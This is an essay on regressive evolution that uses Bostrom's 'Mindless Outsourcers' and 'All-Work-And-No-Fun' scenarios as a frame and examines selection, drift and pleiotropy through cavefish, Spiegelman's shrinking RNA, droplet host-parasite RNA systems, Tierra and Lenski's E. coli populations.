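# Loss of costly traits in evolution and what it suggests about AI

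## The argument from biology and the ways a trait is lost

Organisms lose features as well as gain them. Fish that settle in caves go blind, birds on islands without predators stop flying, and bacteria that live inside insects have a fraction of the genes of their free-living relatives. Biologists call this regressive evolution, and it is common. *Natural selection versus neutral mutation in the evolution of subterranean life* (Culver, Kowalko and Pipan, 2023) repeats an estimate of roughly ten cases of loss for every case in which a lineage built something up. The lost feature typically took energy or materials to make and stopped helping the organism when its surroundings changed.

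Some writers expect artificial minds to lose traits in a similar way. If AI systems or digital copies of people compete for resources, and consciousness, play or affection uses resources without helping them compete, then selection should remove those traits, much as it removed the eyes of cave fish. The biological cases can show how reliably selection removes such traits, how long this takes and what prevents it.

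### Bostrom's two scenarios

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave a careful early version of the argument in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004). He argues against what he calls the Panglossian view, that evolution will go on producing things worth having because it has so far produced minds, language and rising living standards. He describes two ways in which evolution might fail to do so.

In Bostrom's scenario of the "Mindless Outsourcers", people learn to scan a brain in enough detail to run it as software. These "uploads" copy themselves, and engineers learn to separate minds into modules and connect modules from different minds. An upload can then rent its arithmetic, its command of language and even its decisions about its own life from specialist suppliers. Some uploads prefer to keep these functions, as some people prefer to grow their own vegetables, but they are less efficient,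 and the others eventually outcompete them. The result may be a web of modules with no human-like mind anywhere in it. Bostrom compares it to a corporation, which is highly complex but (most people assume) has no consciousness beyond that of its staff. This society would resemble a corporation without the staff, rich and technically brilliant but with nobody to benefit. He grants that the most efficient bundle of abilities might be roughly human-sized if modules worked well only when closely tailored to one another, but he sees no compelling reason to count on this.

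In the other scenario, "All-Work-And-No-Fun", consciousness survives, but the activities people value for their own sake disappear, including humour, love, games, art, friendship and sport. The dispositions behind these activities were adaptive in the human past. Bostrom asks why we should be confident that they will stay adaptive, since the fittest future worker might do nothing but repetitive drudgery.

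Either outcome requires severe competition, which Bostrom expects because uploads and AI systems can be copied. People in rich countries have far fewer children than they could support, so for two centuries economies have outgrown populations and average income has risen. Copying could double the number of uploads or AI systems in days. No economy grows that fast, so average income would fall towards subsistence, leaving little to spend on anything unproductive.

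Bostrom calls agents *eudaemonic* if they keep consciousness and the activities they value for their own sake. They could be "outcompeted" in two senses. Rivals might take over their resources until the eudaemonic agents die out, which is the usual meaning in ecology. Or the eudaemonic agents might survive, perhaps without falling in number, but make up a shrinking share of all agents and hold a shrinking share of all wealth. Bostrom considers even the second outcome a disaster, because the rivals would use up resources that could have supported lives worth living.

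He writes, "This paper will not claim that this is what will happen", and he sees no strong reason either for or against treating these courses as the default. He concludes that if they are the default, only global coordination could prevent them, by changing which kinds of agent reproduce best. He doubts that costly display would preserve play, or that exact copying could stop the ruthless variants from arising.

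Bostrom explicitly sets aside scenarios in which complexity erodes. His agents grow cleverer and more intricate while losing what people value, whereas most regressive evolution ends in something simpler. Blind fish are therefore evidence about only one step in his scenarios, the assumption that agents without a costly, useless feature displace the agents that still have it. Bostrom stipulates this step, but for animals and microbes it is an empirical question, and the answer depends on a few quantities that geneticists can estimate. He also gives a reason to ask how fast selection works, which is that people's behavior doesn't match what selection now favors. Hardly anyone tries to have as many descendants as possible by donating sperm or eggs.

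### Three routes to loss

Selection maintains a trait while it is useful. Mutations that damage the eye arise in every generation, and fish that carry them leave fewer offspring in a sunlit river but not in a dark cave. Biologists call this weakening or ending of the selection that used to maintain a trait *relaxed selection*. It allows the trait to be lost but does not by itself determine how.

The trait may disappear because it uses energy that the animal could put to other purposes. A fish that doesn't build eyes and the brain tissue behind them saves that energy, and this advantage makes the broken gene spread. Geneticists measure the strength of this effect with the *selection coefficient*, s, the relative fitness advantage or disadvantage of a variant. Fitness here means the number of surviving offspring, so carriers of a variant with s = 0.01 leave 1% more of them than non-carriers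 do. A variant reaches *fixation* when every member of the population carries it.

A trait can also be lost when the broken version of a gene brings no advantage. Damaging mutations keep arising, selection doesn't remove them, and some become common through *genetic drift*. Drift is random change in how common a variant is, which occurs because some carriers happen to leave more offspring than others. It is strongest in small populations. Geneticists measure its strength by the *effective population size*, Ne, which is the size of an idealised population that would drift as much as the real one. Ne is usually far smaller than the actual number of individuals. A gene that decays in this way often leaves a recognisable remnant in the genome, called a *pseudogene*.

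A third possibility is that a trait disappears because selection favors a different one. Many genes affect several traits, which is called *pleiotropy*, and a mutation that improves one trait may ruin another. Culver and colleagues review an example from Mexican cavefish. The gene *oca2* helps make the pigment melanin, and albino cave populations carry faulty versions of it. When researchers disabled *oca2* in surface fish of the same species, the fish were albino and slept less. If shorter sleep leaves more time to feed in a cave, which nobody has yet shown, selection for wakefulness would remove the pigment as a side effect, even if the pigment itself was no disadvantage. Separate genes that lie close together on a chromosome can produce a similar pattern, because offspring tend to inherit them together. A correlation between two traits is therefore weak evidence of pleiotropy until someone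 has tested the gene itself.

Selection against cost, neutral decay and pleiotropy can all act on one trait at once. Culver and colleagues complain that most studies of cave animals test for either selection or neutral decay and stop once they find it, although both probably contribute. The distinction matters for the argument about AI because Bostrom's scenarios rely on selection against cost, in which an upload that does its own arithmetic loses to one that rents it more cheaply. Cases of loss through decay or pleiotropy do not support that mechanism.

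### How long loss takes

If a population's actual size equals its effective size, Ne, and each animal carries two copies of every gene, the population holds 2Ne copies of any given gene. A new mutation starts in one of them. If it doesn't affect fitness, the mutated copy has the same chance as any other of reaching fixation, meaning that all future copies descend from it. That chance is 1/(2Ne). If mutation disables each copy at a rate of u per generation, the population produces 2Ne × u disabling mutations per generation. Multiplying that number by the chance of fixation cancels the population size, so neutral disabling mutations reach fixation at a rate of u. The average wait for the appearance of one that will reach fixation is therefore 1/u generations, whatever the population size.

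A mutation with an advantage s is more likely to spread through the whole population than a neutral one. Its chance is about 2s, as long as s is small but well above the limit set by drift. With an advantage of 1%, about 98 of every 100 such mutations are still lost, mostly in the first generations, when the few carriers can easily die or fail to breed. Successful mutations arise at a rate of 2Ne × u × 2s per generation, where Ne is the effective population size and u is the mutation rate. Unlike the rate for neutral mutations, this rate rises with population size, so a successful mutation tends to arise sooner in a larger population.

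The two cases shade into each other. Karakoç, Shoemaker and Lennon (2026), in *Evolutionary bioenergetics of sporulation*, use a standard formula for how much more often a beneficial mutation reaches fixation than a neutral one. In bacteria, which carry one copy of each gene, the ratio is

2Ne·s / (1 − e^(−2Ne·s)).

For animals with two copies of each gene, 4 replaces 2 in both places. When s is zero, the ratio is 1. When Ne·s is large, the ratio grows in proportion to s, which gives the 2s rule. The limit below which drift outweighs selection lies between these cases, at s of about 1/(2Ne) for organisms with two copies of each gene and 1/Ne for those with one. This limit is approximate, and the change across it is gradual. At exactly s = 1/(2Ne), a beneficial mutation in an animal population reaches fixation about 2.3 times as often as a neutral one.

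Suppose Ne is 1,000 and mutation disables the gene once in a million copies per generation. If the loss is neutral, the average wait is 1,000,000 generations. The population produces 0.002 disabling mutations per generation. If the loss brings an advantage of s = 0.01, 20 times the drift limit of 0.0005, 2% of these mutations succeed, or one every 25,000 generations on average. The successful mutation then takes about 1,500 generations to spread, from the approximation (2/s) × ln(2Ne).

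Few complex traits depend on only one gene. If breaking any one of 100 genes eliminates the trait, disabling mutations arise 100 times as often, so the waits for them are a hundredth as long. A mutation still takes the same time to spread.

| | One gene can break the trait | Any of 100 genes can |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral loss: average wait | 1,000,000 generations | 10,000 generations |
| Loss with s = 0.01: average wait | 25,000 generations | 250 generations |
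| Loss with s = 0.01: time to spread | about 1,500 generations | about 1,500 generations |

With the larger target, a disabling mutation takes longer to spread than to appear. *Standing genetic variation*, the variants present before conditions changed, can remove the wait for a new mutation. But breaking a trait is much quicker than erasing the genes behind it. Once one gene has failed, the other 99 may have no use either, but each decays at a rate of only one in a million per generation, so most would remain intact for hundreds of thousands of generations.

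These waits are averages, and actual waits vary widely. Culver and colleagues give a formula for the probability that a neutral mutation has reached fixation by a given generation. With the numbers above, that probability is about 10% after 110,000 generations and 63% after a million. The example also makes selection look faster than it often is, because it assumes that an animal gains the 1% advantage from a single broken copy of the gene. For many genes, one working copy is enough to build the trait, so only animals that inherit two broken copies benefit. For such recessive mutations, the population geneticist Motoo Kimura's approximation, the square root of 2s/(πNe), gives a chance of fixation near 0.25%, down from 2%, and the wait rises to about 200,000 generations.

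Even so, the difference between selection and decay is large enough to be useful as evidence. Culver and colleagues describe a model of cave populations in which selection outweighs neutral mutation whenever the population is younger than 1/u. If a young population has lost a trait that can be broken only by mutations in a few genes, neutral decay is an unlikely explanation.

### Energy cost and fitness cost

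The share of an animal's energy that an organ uses does not directly give s, the selective advantage of losing the organ. Selection acts only on differences in the number of surviving offspring, so losing an organ that uses 5% of an animal's energy need not give an s of about 5%.

The best-developed attempt to get from one to the other concerns single genes. Lynch and Marinov (2015), in *The bioenergetic costs of a gene*, added up what a gene costs a cell in ATP, the molecule that cells spend as fuel, and divided by the cell's lifetime budget. The bill includes copying the DNA, transcribing it into RNA and translating the RNA into protein. The textbook chapter *The Costs of Cellular Features* (2022) explains the conversion to fitness. A cell that must gather a given percentage more energy before it can divide takes that percentage longer to do so, and the resulting selective disadvantage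 is about 0.69 times the trait's share of the budget. (The 0.69 is the natural logarithm of 2, which converts a delay per division into a continuous growth rate.)

The chapter's figures below are for a stretch of 1,000 DNA letters, about the length of a bacterial gene, that the cell copies but never uses.

| Kind of cell | Share of energy budget | Typical Ne | Drift limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bacterium | 3 in a million | about 100 million | 1 in 100 million |
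| Yeast-sized cell | 1 in 10 million | 1 million to 100 million | 1 in a million to 1 in 100 million |
| Cell of a larger animal | 1 in 100 million | 10,000 (some vertebrates) to 1 million (invertebrates) | 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 2 million |

In the bacterium, the burden is 300 times the drift limit, or about 200 times after the conversion to fitness, and selection can remove even a useless insertion of ten letters. In the animal, the burden of the same stretch of DNA is far too small for selection to act on, so the DNA is effectively neutral. Larger cells have larger budgets, so the same DNA takes up a smaller share, and larger organisms have smaller populations, which raises the drift limit.

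A cell uses much more energy to express a gene than to store it. Schavemaker and Lynch (2025), in *Bioenergetics and the Evolution of Cellular Traits*, cite an estimate that duplicating the median yeast gene, and with it the gene's output, takes about 47 millionths of the cell's energy budget, several hundred times the figure for the bare DNA in the table. Most of that energy goes into making protein. *the cost of new gene* (2015), a blog post, quotes Lynch and Marinov's suggestion that translation can use enough energy for selection to act on even in multicellular species, which may be why duplicate genes are so often silenced. Whole structures take even more energy. In most of 200 single-celled species, building the flagella used for swimming took between 0.1% and 40% of the budget.

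The accuracy of the conversion is less settled. Hinczewski and a colleague gave the equality between energy share and fitness cost a firmer mathematical basis, but he described it as a long-standing, unproven hypothesis. The obvious test is to make a cell produce something useless and measure its growth. Schavemaker and Lynch describe a similar experiment, in which researchers forced bacteria to make the enzymes for digesting lactose when there was no lactose to digest. Growth fell by more than the energy accounting predicted. The surplus proteins may have interfered with other processes or tied up the machinery that folds proteins, effects that the accounting doesn't include.

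Estimates of a trait's fitness cost can also be too high. Where food is plentiful and some other nutrient limits growth, diverting energy-rich materials to a useless trait may barely reduce the number of offspring a cell leaves. A trait that looks wasteful in one environment can also be useful in another. *A Comparison of the Costs and Benefits of Bacterial Gene Expression* examined most of the proteins that *E. coli* makes while growing on glucose and found that 31% of protein production came from genes with no detectable benefit there, or about 22% after correcting for genes that duplicate one another's functions. Some of those proteins presumably help on other foods or under stress, so counting all of their production as a fitness cost would overstate the cost to any bacterium that does not live on glucose alone.

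Spore formation in the bacterium *Bacillus subtilis* shows that using a trait can take far more energy than copying its genes. A spore is a dormant, tough-coated cell that can survive starvation. Karakoç and colleagues estimate that making and reviving one takes roughly 10% of the cell's energy budget. A population that always has food makes no spores and keeps the genes for them switched off, so it spends almost nothing on the trait beyond copying the unused DNA. Deletions arise about a third as often as single-letter substitutions in *Bacillus*, which favours slow decay of the unused genes. But the researchers found that for deletions of around 1,000 letters, the advantage of carrying less DNA outweighs this lower rate, so selection can remove even unused genes from a bacterium. In a vertebrate with an Ne of 10,000, the advantage of losing an unused stretch of the same length is about 5,000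 times too small for selection to remove it, so the stretch would have to decay in place.

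## Self-copying RNA that shrank in the test tube

An unused stretch of DNA takes up only a few millionths of a bacterium's energy, because the cell does so much besides copying DNA. For a bare molecule in a test tube, reproduction consists only of copying. A molecule half as long takes roughly half as long to copy, so almost any useless sequence puts a molecule at a large disadvantage. In the 1960s Sol Spiegelman, a molecular biologist at the University of Illinois, used such molecules to watch selection remove unused sequence in about 14 hours of copying.

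### The 1967 experiment

Spiegelman worked with Qβ, a virus that infects the bacterium *E. coli*. Its genome is a single strand of RNA about 4,200 bases long. Its genes encode the virus's coat proteins and one part of a replicase, the enzyme that copies the RNA. The bacterium supplies the enzyme's other parts. According to the National Library of Medicine's *RNA Replicase and Spiegelman's "Little Monster," 1961-1969*, the replicase copied Qβ RNA and no other natural RNA that Spiegelman's team tried. In 1965 the team let the purified enzyme copy the RNA in a tube, moved a little of the product to a fresh tube, and repeated this fifteen times. The RNA in the last tube still produced viruses when the team added it to bacteria without cell walls.

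Two years later, Mills, Peterson and Spiegelman changed the procedure to favour fast copying (*An Extracellular Darwinian Experiment with a Self-Duplicating Nucleic Acid Molecule*, 1967). They put 0.2 micrograms of Qβ RNA, roughly 100 billion molecules, into a quarter of a millilitre of solution with the enzyme and the building blocks of RNA. After 20 minutes at 35°C, they moved 0.02 millilitres into a fresh tube. Each transfer diluted the RNA 12.5-fold, so any kind of molecule that multiplied less than that between transfers became scarcer.

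The experimenters then shortened the reactions to 15 minutes starting at transfer 14, 10 minutes at transfer 30, 7 at transfer 39 and 5 at transfer 53. Molecules that the enzyme finished copying early made up more of the next tube. None of the virus's genes were useful in the tubes, because the RNA no longer had to build a coat or enter a cell, and the experimenters supplied fresh enzyme each time.

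After the fourth transfer, the RNA no longer produced viruses. By the ninth, two shorter kinds had replaced the original full-length molecule. Both were shorter still by the 30th. From the 38th on, the samples showed only one size of RNA, which kept shrinking. By the 74th, the RNA had lost about 83% of its original length.

The surviving molecule multiplied 15 times as fast as the virus's RNA. Its shorter length explains only part of this. Because it was 17% of the original length, the same rate of RNA synthesis would yield about six times as many molecules. But the enzyme also joined bases 2.6 times as fast when it copied the short molecule, and Mills and colleagues inferred that the short molecule interacted with the enzyme more efficiently. It also had a larger share of the base guanine. Selection had therefore changed the remaining RNA as well as shortening it.

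Of the three routes to loss, this is plainly selection against cost. With so many molecules in each tube, drift had almost no influence, and neutral decay could not have produced a 15-fold increase in copying speed. The conditions were also about as favourable to loss as possible, because the environment never changed and the experimenters selected only for speed and supplied everything else the RNA needed.

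### How short the molecule became

Popular accounts often get the final length wrong. *Spiegelman's Monster*, an article from the Swiss research centre NCCR RNA & Disease, says the RNA shrank from 4,500 bases to 220 after "74 generations". Levisohn and Spiegelman (1969), in *Further Extracellular Darwinian Experiments with Replicating RNA Molecules*, state that the 1967 product kept 550 of the original 3,600 bases. The chemist Manfred Eigen, whose laboratory later took up these experiments, gives about 500 in an interview for Web of Stories. The article's generation count is also wrong. The 74 were transfers, and the RNA increased 12.5-fold at each one, which takes between three and four doublings, so the molecules went through about 270 doublings in total.

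The original estimate of the Qβ genome's length was too low. Biologists now put it at about 4,217 bases, so a survivor of 550 bases had lost about 87% of the genome, rather than 83%. Linda Hall Library's *Sol Spiegelman* (2022) combines the old percentage with the modern length to get 700 bases, which is probably too many.

The figure of 220 refers to a different molecule, 218 bases long, which Kacian, Mills and colleagues introduced five years later in *A Replicating RNA Molecule Suitable for a Detailed Analysis of Extracellular Evolution* (1972). They wanted a molecule small enough to sequence completely. It was not the end point of the 74 transfers, and it may not descend from the virus's genome. In *Evidence for De Novo Production of Self-Replicating and Environmentally Adapted RNA Structures* (1975), Sumper and Luce list it among the RNAs that appear when the enzyme and building blocks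 are left in a tube without added RNA. Other researchers had attributed these RNAs to traces of RNA contaminating the enzyme. Sumper and Luce argued that the enzyme assembles them from scratch, partly because, at low concentrations of building blocks, about five added strands were enough to start copying, yet no RNA appeared when none was added.

Researchers have since found still shorter molecules that multiply in a tube.

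| Published | Length in bases | Where the molecule came from |
|---|---|---|
| 1967 | about 550 | Qβ genome, after 74 transfers |
| 1972 | 218 | Qβ enzyme; RNA of this type appears with none added |
| 1975 | 114 | Qβ enzyme with no RNA added |
| 1975 | 90 to 100 | Qβ enzyme with no RNA added, in the presence of a drug |
| 1997 | 48 and 54 | a 220-base piece of the HIV genome, copied by other enzymes |

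*Nucleotide sequence of microvariant RNA* (Mills, Kramer and colleagues, 1975) describes the 114-base molecule. Only the first and last rows record a known longer molecule that shrank. The last comes from Oehlenschläger and Eigen, who repeated the selection for speed with two other enzymes. One, from HIV, copies RNA into DNA, and the other, from the virus T7, transcribes the DNA back into RNA. Two short forms appeared after two transfers and displaced the 220-base original over the next thirty. They probably arose when the HIV enzyme jumped from one part of the strand to another, skipping the bases in between. Since RNA also shrank with these enzymes, the shrinkage in 1967 is unlikely to have depended on a peculiarity of the Qβ enzyme.

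Such a molecule retains mainly the sites that the enzymes need to start and finish a copy. Losing other parts makes copying faster, but the enzymes do not copy a molecule that has a deletion in one of these sites, however short it is. The molecule therefore has a minimum length, which depends on the copying system. In the 1997 system, copying starts from short pieces of DNA called primers, which must pair with the ends of the molecule. The primer sites probably take up most of a 48-base molecule.

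In *Autonomous Role of 3′-Terminal CCCA in Directing Transcription of RNAs*, Tretheway, Yoshinari and Dreher (2001) found that just four bases, CCCA, at one end of templates about 30 bases long direct the Qβ enzyme where to start copying. Sustaining a population is harder than copying a strand once, because the complementary strand the enzyme makes must separate from the original and then serve as a template itself. Of about a trillion random sequences of 50 to 77 bases placed between suitable ends, the enzyme amplified only a few. Mills and colleagues had already noted that their shortened variants could complete the cycle but random fragments of the virus's RNA could not.

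Levisohn and Spiegelman then tested whether these shortened molecules could still adapt. They first kept one of the four building blocks scarce. After 50 transfers in two series, they had a variant that multiplied 56% faster under those conditions than an earlier fast-growing variant. It was no shorter, and its overall composition was the same. They then added tubercidin, an inhibitor that resembles one of the building blocks and slows copying when the enzyme inserts it into the growing strand. After 19 transfers, a resistant variant doubled every 2.0 minutes in the presence of the drug, compared with 4.1 minutes for its parent. Without the drug, both doubled in one minute. The resistant variant took up as much tubercidin as its parent, so resistance did not come from taking up less of the drug, and the experiments did not identify what caused it.

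The inhibitor changed the RNA's sequence but did not reverse the loss. Spiegelman believed that before the first cells existed, selection could have "pushed nucleic acid molecules to greater and greater length", as quoted by the National Library of Medicine, but his own variants hardly changed in length. In Sumper and Luce's experiments with other drugs, the resistant molecules were less than half the length of the 218-base RNA, and some that appeared in the presence of the dye acridine orange could no longer multiply without it.

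### RNA that must encode its own enzyme

Spiegelman's molecules could lose the replicase gene and still be copied because each new tube contained replicase. Norikazu Ichihashi, Ryo Mizuuchi and their colleagues in Japan built a system without ready-made replicase. Their RNA carries the gene for the virus's part of the Qβ replicase, and they enclose it in microscopic water droplets in oil, together with the bacterial machinery that translates RNA into protein. Copying begins only after this machinery has made the viral part of the enzyme from the RNA in the same droplet.

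In *Emergence and diversification of a host-parasite RNA ecosystem through Darwinian evolution* (2020), Furubayashi, Ueda and colleagues ran this system for 120 rounds. In each round they kept the droplets at 37°C for five hours, replaced 80% of them with fresh RNA-free droplets, and stirred the mixture so that droplets fused and split. The full-length RNA started at about 2,040 bases and was still about that length after 600 hours. It had carried some spare sequence in the past. *Structural transition of replicable RNAs during in vitro evolution with Qβ replicase* describes an earlier selection experiment that began with 2,125 bases and included two deletions, but neither experiment produced a loss like the one in 1967.

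Short RNAs still appeared within two rounds. When the enzyme makes a copying error that joins two distant parts of the strand, the new molecule can lack the replicase gene but keep both ends, which the enzyme recognises. The researchers call such a molecule a parasite because it multiplies only where a full-length "host" RNA supplies the enzyme. The first parasites were about 220 bases long. Others, of about 1,070 and 510 bases, became visible only late in the experiment, and some were identical to a host from the same round except for the missing stretch.

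A parasite has a large advantage over a host in the same droplet. When Furubayashi and colleagues mixed the original host with an early parasite in equal numbers, the parasite multiplied about 200-fold and the host less than twofold. The droplets prevent this advantage from eliminating the gene for the enzyme, because parasites in a droplet without a host have no enzyme and make no copies, while a host in a parasite-free droplet multiplies undisturbed. Dividing the solution therefore gives the RNA that makes the enzyme a larger share of the enzyme's benefit. In *Host–parasite oscillation dynamics and evolution in a compartmentalized RNA replication system* (2016), Bansho, Furubayashi and colleagues found that hosts and parasites rose and fell in the typical alternating cycles only when droplets kept them apart.

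The hosts also evolved defences, including mutations in the replicase gene that made the enzyme worse at copying the short parasites in particular. A host from round 99 multiplied about 700-fold alongside the same early parasite that had overwhelmed its ancestor. Selection could improve the enzyme because the hosts had kept its gene, which the 1967 molecules had lost.

These results all came from a single run. *Evolutionary transition from a single RNA replicator to a multiple replicator network* (Mizuuchi, Furubayashi and Ichihashi, 2022) extended that run to 240 rounds and started two more lines from a sample taken at about round 75. The hosts remained about 2,000 bases long. In the main run, three host lineages and two parasite lineages coexisted for roughly the last 50 rounds, and one host made an enzyme that copied all five kinds of RNA. The two additional lines also diversified and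 came to coexist.

Selection in the droplets preserved the gene in the population, but not in every full-length RNA. Mizuuchi and colleagues mention an earlier experiment in which about 60% of the host RNAs made no functional enzyme because of random mutations. Such an RNA relies on other hosts for the enzyme, much as some bacteria rely on their neighbours for a product they no longer make, but it takes as long to copy as a working host.

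RNA in droplets can even grow longer. Ueda, Mizuuchi and Ichihashi (2023), in *Emergence of linkage between cooperative RNA replicators encoding replication and metabolic enzymes*, started with two RNAs that depended on each other. One had 2,041 bases and encoded the replicase. The other had 752 bases and encoded an enzyme that made one of the building blocks. After two successive experiments of 46 and 79 rounds, the researchers found molecules in which the two were joined end to end. These had accumulated mutations of their own, which suggests that they had been multiplying for some time. A joined molecule takes longer to copy, but it keeps both genes in the same droplet. The joined form was only less than a tenth as common as either separate RNA. To get this result, the researchers had to dilute the droplets 100-fold instead of fivefold when RNA became abundant. When they omitted this step,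 parasites multiplied until both cooperating RNAs fell below detectable levels.

The most recent work shows that the outcome depends heavily on how the droplets are mixed. The group had built a flow reactor, described in *Automated in vitro evolution of a translation-coupled RNA replication system*, to replace the laborious transfers by hand. It stirs the droplets gently but continuously, so RNAs from different droplets meet more often than when they are mixed once every five hours. In this reactor the hosts copied themselves poorly, their concentration fell and the variety of RNAs shrank, as AZoLifeSciences' *Study Shows Environmental Mixing Drives Primitive RNA to Extinction* (2026) reports. The group's preprint is titled *Experimental evolution toward extinction in a molecular host-parasite system*. Molecules without the gene could multiply indefinitely in Spiegelman's tubes, but in the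 droplets they run out of enzyme once the hosts are gone.

### Tierra

Selection for fast copying has shortened computer programs too. Around 1990 the ecologist Thomas Ray built Tierra, a simulated computer, and placed a single hand-written program of 80 instructions in its memory. The program measured its own length, reserved a block of memory, copied itself into the block one instruction at a time and started the copy. Ray gave the programs no other task. Tierra introduced random errors and removed programs, mostly the oldest, when memory filled up.

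Parasitic programs 45 instructions long soon appeared. A mutation in one bit had changed the marker for the start of the copying routine into the marker for the end of the program. The mutant therefore measured itself as 45 instructions long and left the routine out of its offspring, which ran a neighbouring program's copying routine instead. Like the parasitic RNAs, these parasites could not multiply without hosts.

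Other lineages grew shorter and kept the ability to copy themselves. The shortest self-copier had 22 instructions and needed 146 processing steps to reproduce, against 839 for the ancestor. It was more than a quarter of the ancestor's length but reproduced almost six times as fast, so its code had also become more efficient. Some programs gained speed by adding instructions to their copying loop, which then copied three instructions per pass instead of one and spent less time on counting and jumping back.

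Short programs benefited most when Tierra gave every program the same amount of processing time. Ray could also allot time in proportion to length, which removed the automatic advantage of being short. In genetic programming, where the system chooses which programs to copy by their scores on some task, code tends to grow instead.

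## Unused functions in laboratory microbes

The RNA in Spiegelman's tubes needed little more than the sites where copying starts and ends. A bacterium in a flask of sugar solution still needs the genes for building its proteins, membranes and DNA from that one food. Only its genes for other foods and other conditions go unused. Biologists have followed some of these unused genes for tens of thousands of generations to see whether they disappear, and why.

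### Lenski's twelve populations

In 1988 the biologist Richard Lenski founded 12 populations of *E. coli* from a single clone. Each grows at 37°C in 10 millilitres of liquid containing a little glucose, the only food there that the ancestor could use. Every day the researchers move 1% of each culture to a fresh flask, where it grows a hundredfold in about 6.6 generations. In *Consequences of Ecological Specialization in Long-Term Evolving Populations of Escherichia coli*, a dissertation from Lenski's laboratory, Cooper (2000) asked whether these bacteria lost other abilities as they adapted to glucose, and whether selection or decay was responsible.

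The populations never mix, so if all 12 lose the same function, the shared loss is unlikely to be a coincidence. The researchers freeze a sample every 500 generations and can later revive the ancestor and its descendants to find out when a function disappeared. They can also grow two strains in one flask and calculate relative fitness by counting the colonies of each before and after, rather than estimating it from how much energy a function uses.

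Within the first 8,500 generations, three populations acquired defects in DNA repair that raised their mutation rate about 100-fold, making them what biologists call mutators. This accident allowed another test of whether neutral decay or selection removes unused functions. Mutators should lose the functions far sooner than the other populations if the cause is neutral decay, but the mutation rate should matter much less if the cause is selection, because populations this large already produce plenty of beneficial mutations.

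### The loss of ribose use

The ancestor could also live on ribose, a sugar absent from the flasks. By generation 500, cells that couldn't use ribose had taken over seven of the 12 populations. By generation 2,000, after about ten months, they made up 97% to 100% of every population.

In this strain, a piece of mobile DNA called IS150 lies next to the ribose genes. When a new copy inserts nearby, the DNA between the two copies can drop out and take ribose genes with it. Cooper examined one clone from each population and found such deletions in 11 of the 12. The other clone came from a small minority that could still use ribose. To measure how often the deletions arise, he grew 56 fresh cultures of the ancestor and counted the mutants, which gave a rate of about 5.4 per 100,000 cells per generation. Ordinary mutations in the whole 7,000-letter stretch arise less than a tenth as often, and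 most would leave it working.

Losing the ability to use ribose also gave the bacteria an advantage. Cooper isolated seven new mutants from the ancestor, so that other mutations in the evolved populations could not affect the result, and competed each against the ancestor on glucose. On average the mutants grew 1.4% faster, which increases their numbers relative to the ancestor by about 1% with each doubling, or an s of about 0.01. In later work the team put the ribose genes back into two mutants and deleted them from another strain by a different method. In every comparison, the bacteria without the genes outgrew those with them.

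Copying less DNA saves too little energy to explain this advantage. Copying 7,000 letters takes about 1 part in 50,000 of a bacterium's energy, and the measured advantage is several hundred times larger. The seven deletions also differed in length, but Cooper detected no difference in the advantages they gave. All seven removed the sequence that switches on the ribose genes, so the advantage probably comes from silencing those genes, although Cooper did not find out why that helps.

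He then calculated how long the mutants would take to make up half of a population. Selection alone, starting from one mutant cell, would take 1,774 generations. Mutation alone would take 18,519 by his formula, or about 12,800 by the usual formula for exponential decay. Both together would take 781.

Many populations changed even faster than that because other mutations, with advantages of around 10%, were spreading at the same time. These bacteria reproduce without exchanging genes, so a ribose deletion in the same cell as one of those mutations spread along with it, which biologists call hitchhiking. In a few populations the ribose users temporarily recovered, presumably because a strongly beneficial mutation had arisen in a cell that could still use ribose.

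Parallel loss is therefore weaker evidence of selection than it looks. Selection did favour losing ribose use, but mutations this frequent would eventually have removed it from all 12 populations even if the loss had brought no advantage. Other experiments on glucose have produced the same loss. *Emerging Adaptive Strategies Under Temperature Fluctuations in a Laboratory Evolution Experiment* describes a ribose deletion that became fixed in a separate *E. coli* population. It cites *Tempo and mode of genome evolution in a 50,000-generation experiment* (Tenaillon, Barrick and colleagues, 2016), which analysed 264 genomes from Lenski's populations, as further evidence that the deletions evolve repeatedly.

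### Trade-offs or accumulated mutations

In *The Origins of Specialization* (2014), Cooper recalls wondering as a student whether the populations had become glucose specialists. A colleague thought it obvious that they had, saying Cooper had "selected for streamlined *E. coli* that have scuttled unused functions".

His first broad test seemed to support this. He used commercial plates with 95 wells, each holding a different carbon source and a dye that changes colour as cells respire. Sixty-four of the wells gave useful readings. The populations as a group had become worse at using nine carbon sources by generation 2,000 and 16 by generation 10,000, and the number was still 16 at generation 20,000. Complete losses were rare, except for the loss of the ability to use ribose.

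Cooper and Lenski attributed the decline mainly to trade-offs, or antagonistic pleiotropy, in which mutations that helped the bacteria on glucose made them worse at using other foods. The term also covers the ribose deletions, where losing the function was itself beneficial. Most of the losses came early, when adaptation to glucose was fastest, and affected the same foods in most populations. Neutral mutations should have produced slow, scattered losses.

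The results from the mutator populations supported the same conclusion. Cooper estimated that at the normal mutation rate, drift would fix only about 25 mutations in 10,000 generations, and perhaps one of these would affect the readings. For each of the two earliest mutators, Cooper estimated 70 or more detectable mutations. Yet the mutators had not lost significantly more functions than the other populations. This surprised Cooper, who suggested that the plates might miss mutations with small effects.

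Leiby and Marx (2014), in *Metabolic Erosion Primarily Through Mutation Accumulation, and Not Tradeoffs, Drives Limited Evolution*, found a larger problem with the plates. They repeated the test on bacteria from generations 20,000 and 50,000 and again saw declines on nearly every food, including glucose. But the populations had become about 70% fitter on glucose by generation 20,000, so a weaker dye reading did not mean poorer growth. One population had also evolved the ability to live on citrate, another ingredient of the medium, and the plates did not detect that either.

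Leiby and Marx therefore measured growth rates directly, in shaken cultures with one food at a time. In 156 of 702 combinations of strain and food, the cells respired without growing. Even after they excluded these and a few cases of growth without respiration, respiration explained only 18% of the variation in growth rate.

The table compares the evolved strains with the ancestor on the 22 foods that the ancestor could grow on within two days. It counts each combination of one strain and one food separately. The plates had shown parallel declines on most of these foods, which should have made losses easier to find.

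| Strains | Generation | Faster than ancestor | Slower than ancestor | Share slower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal mutation rate | 20,000 | 118 | 58 | 33% |
| Mutators | 20,000 | 47 | 41 | 47% |
| Normal mutation rate | 50,000 | 80 | 52 | 39% |
| Mutators | 50,000 | 39 | 115 | 75% |

After 50,000 generations, the strains with a normal mutation rate still grew faster than the ancestor more often than they grew slower. The mutators deteriorated badly, as neutral decay predicts, and five of the seven declined on almost every food except those they had evolved to use. The statistical test for this comparison treats every combination of strain and food as independent, which overstates its certainty because a few strains account for most of the losses. But the difference is large, and it widened as the mutators had more time to accumulate damage.

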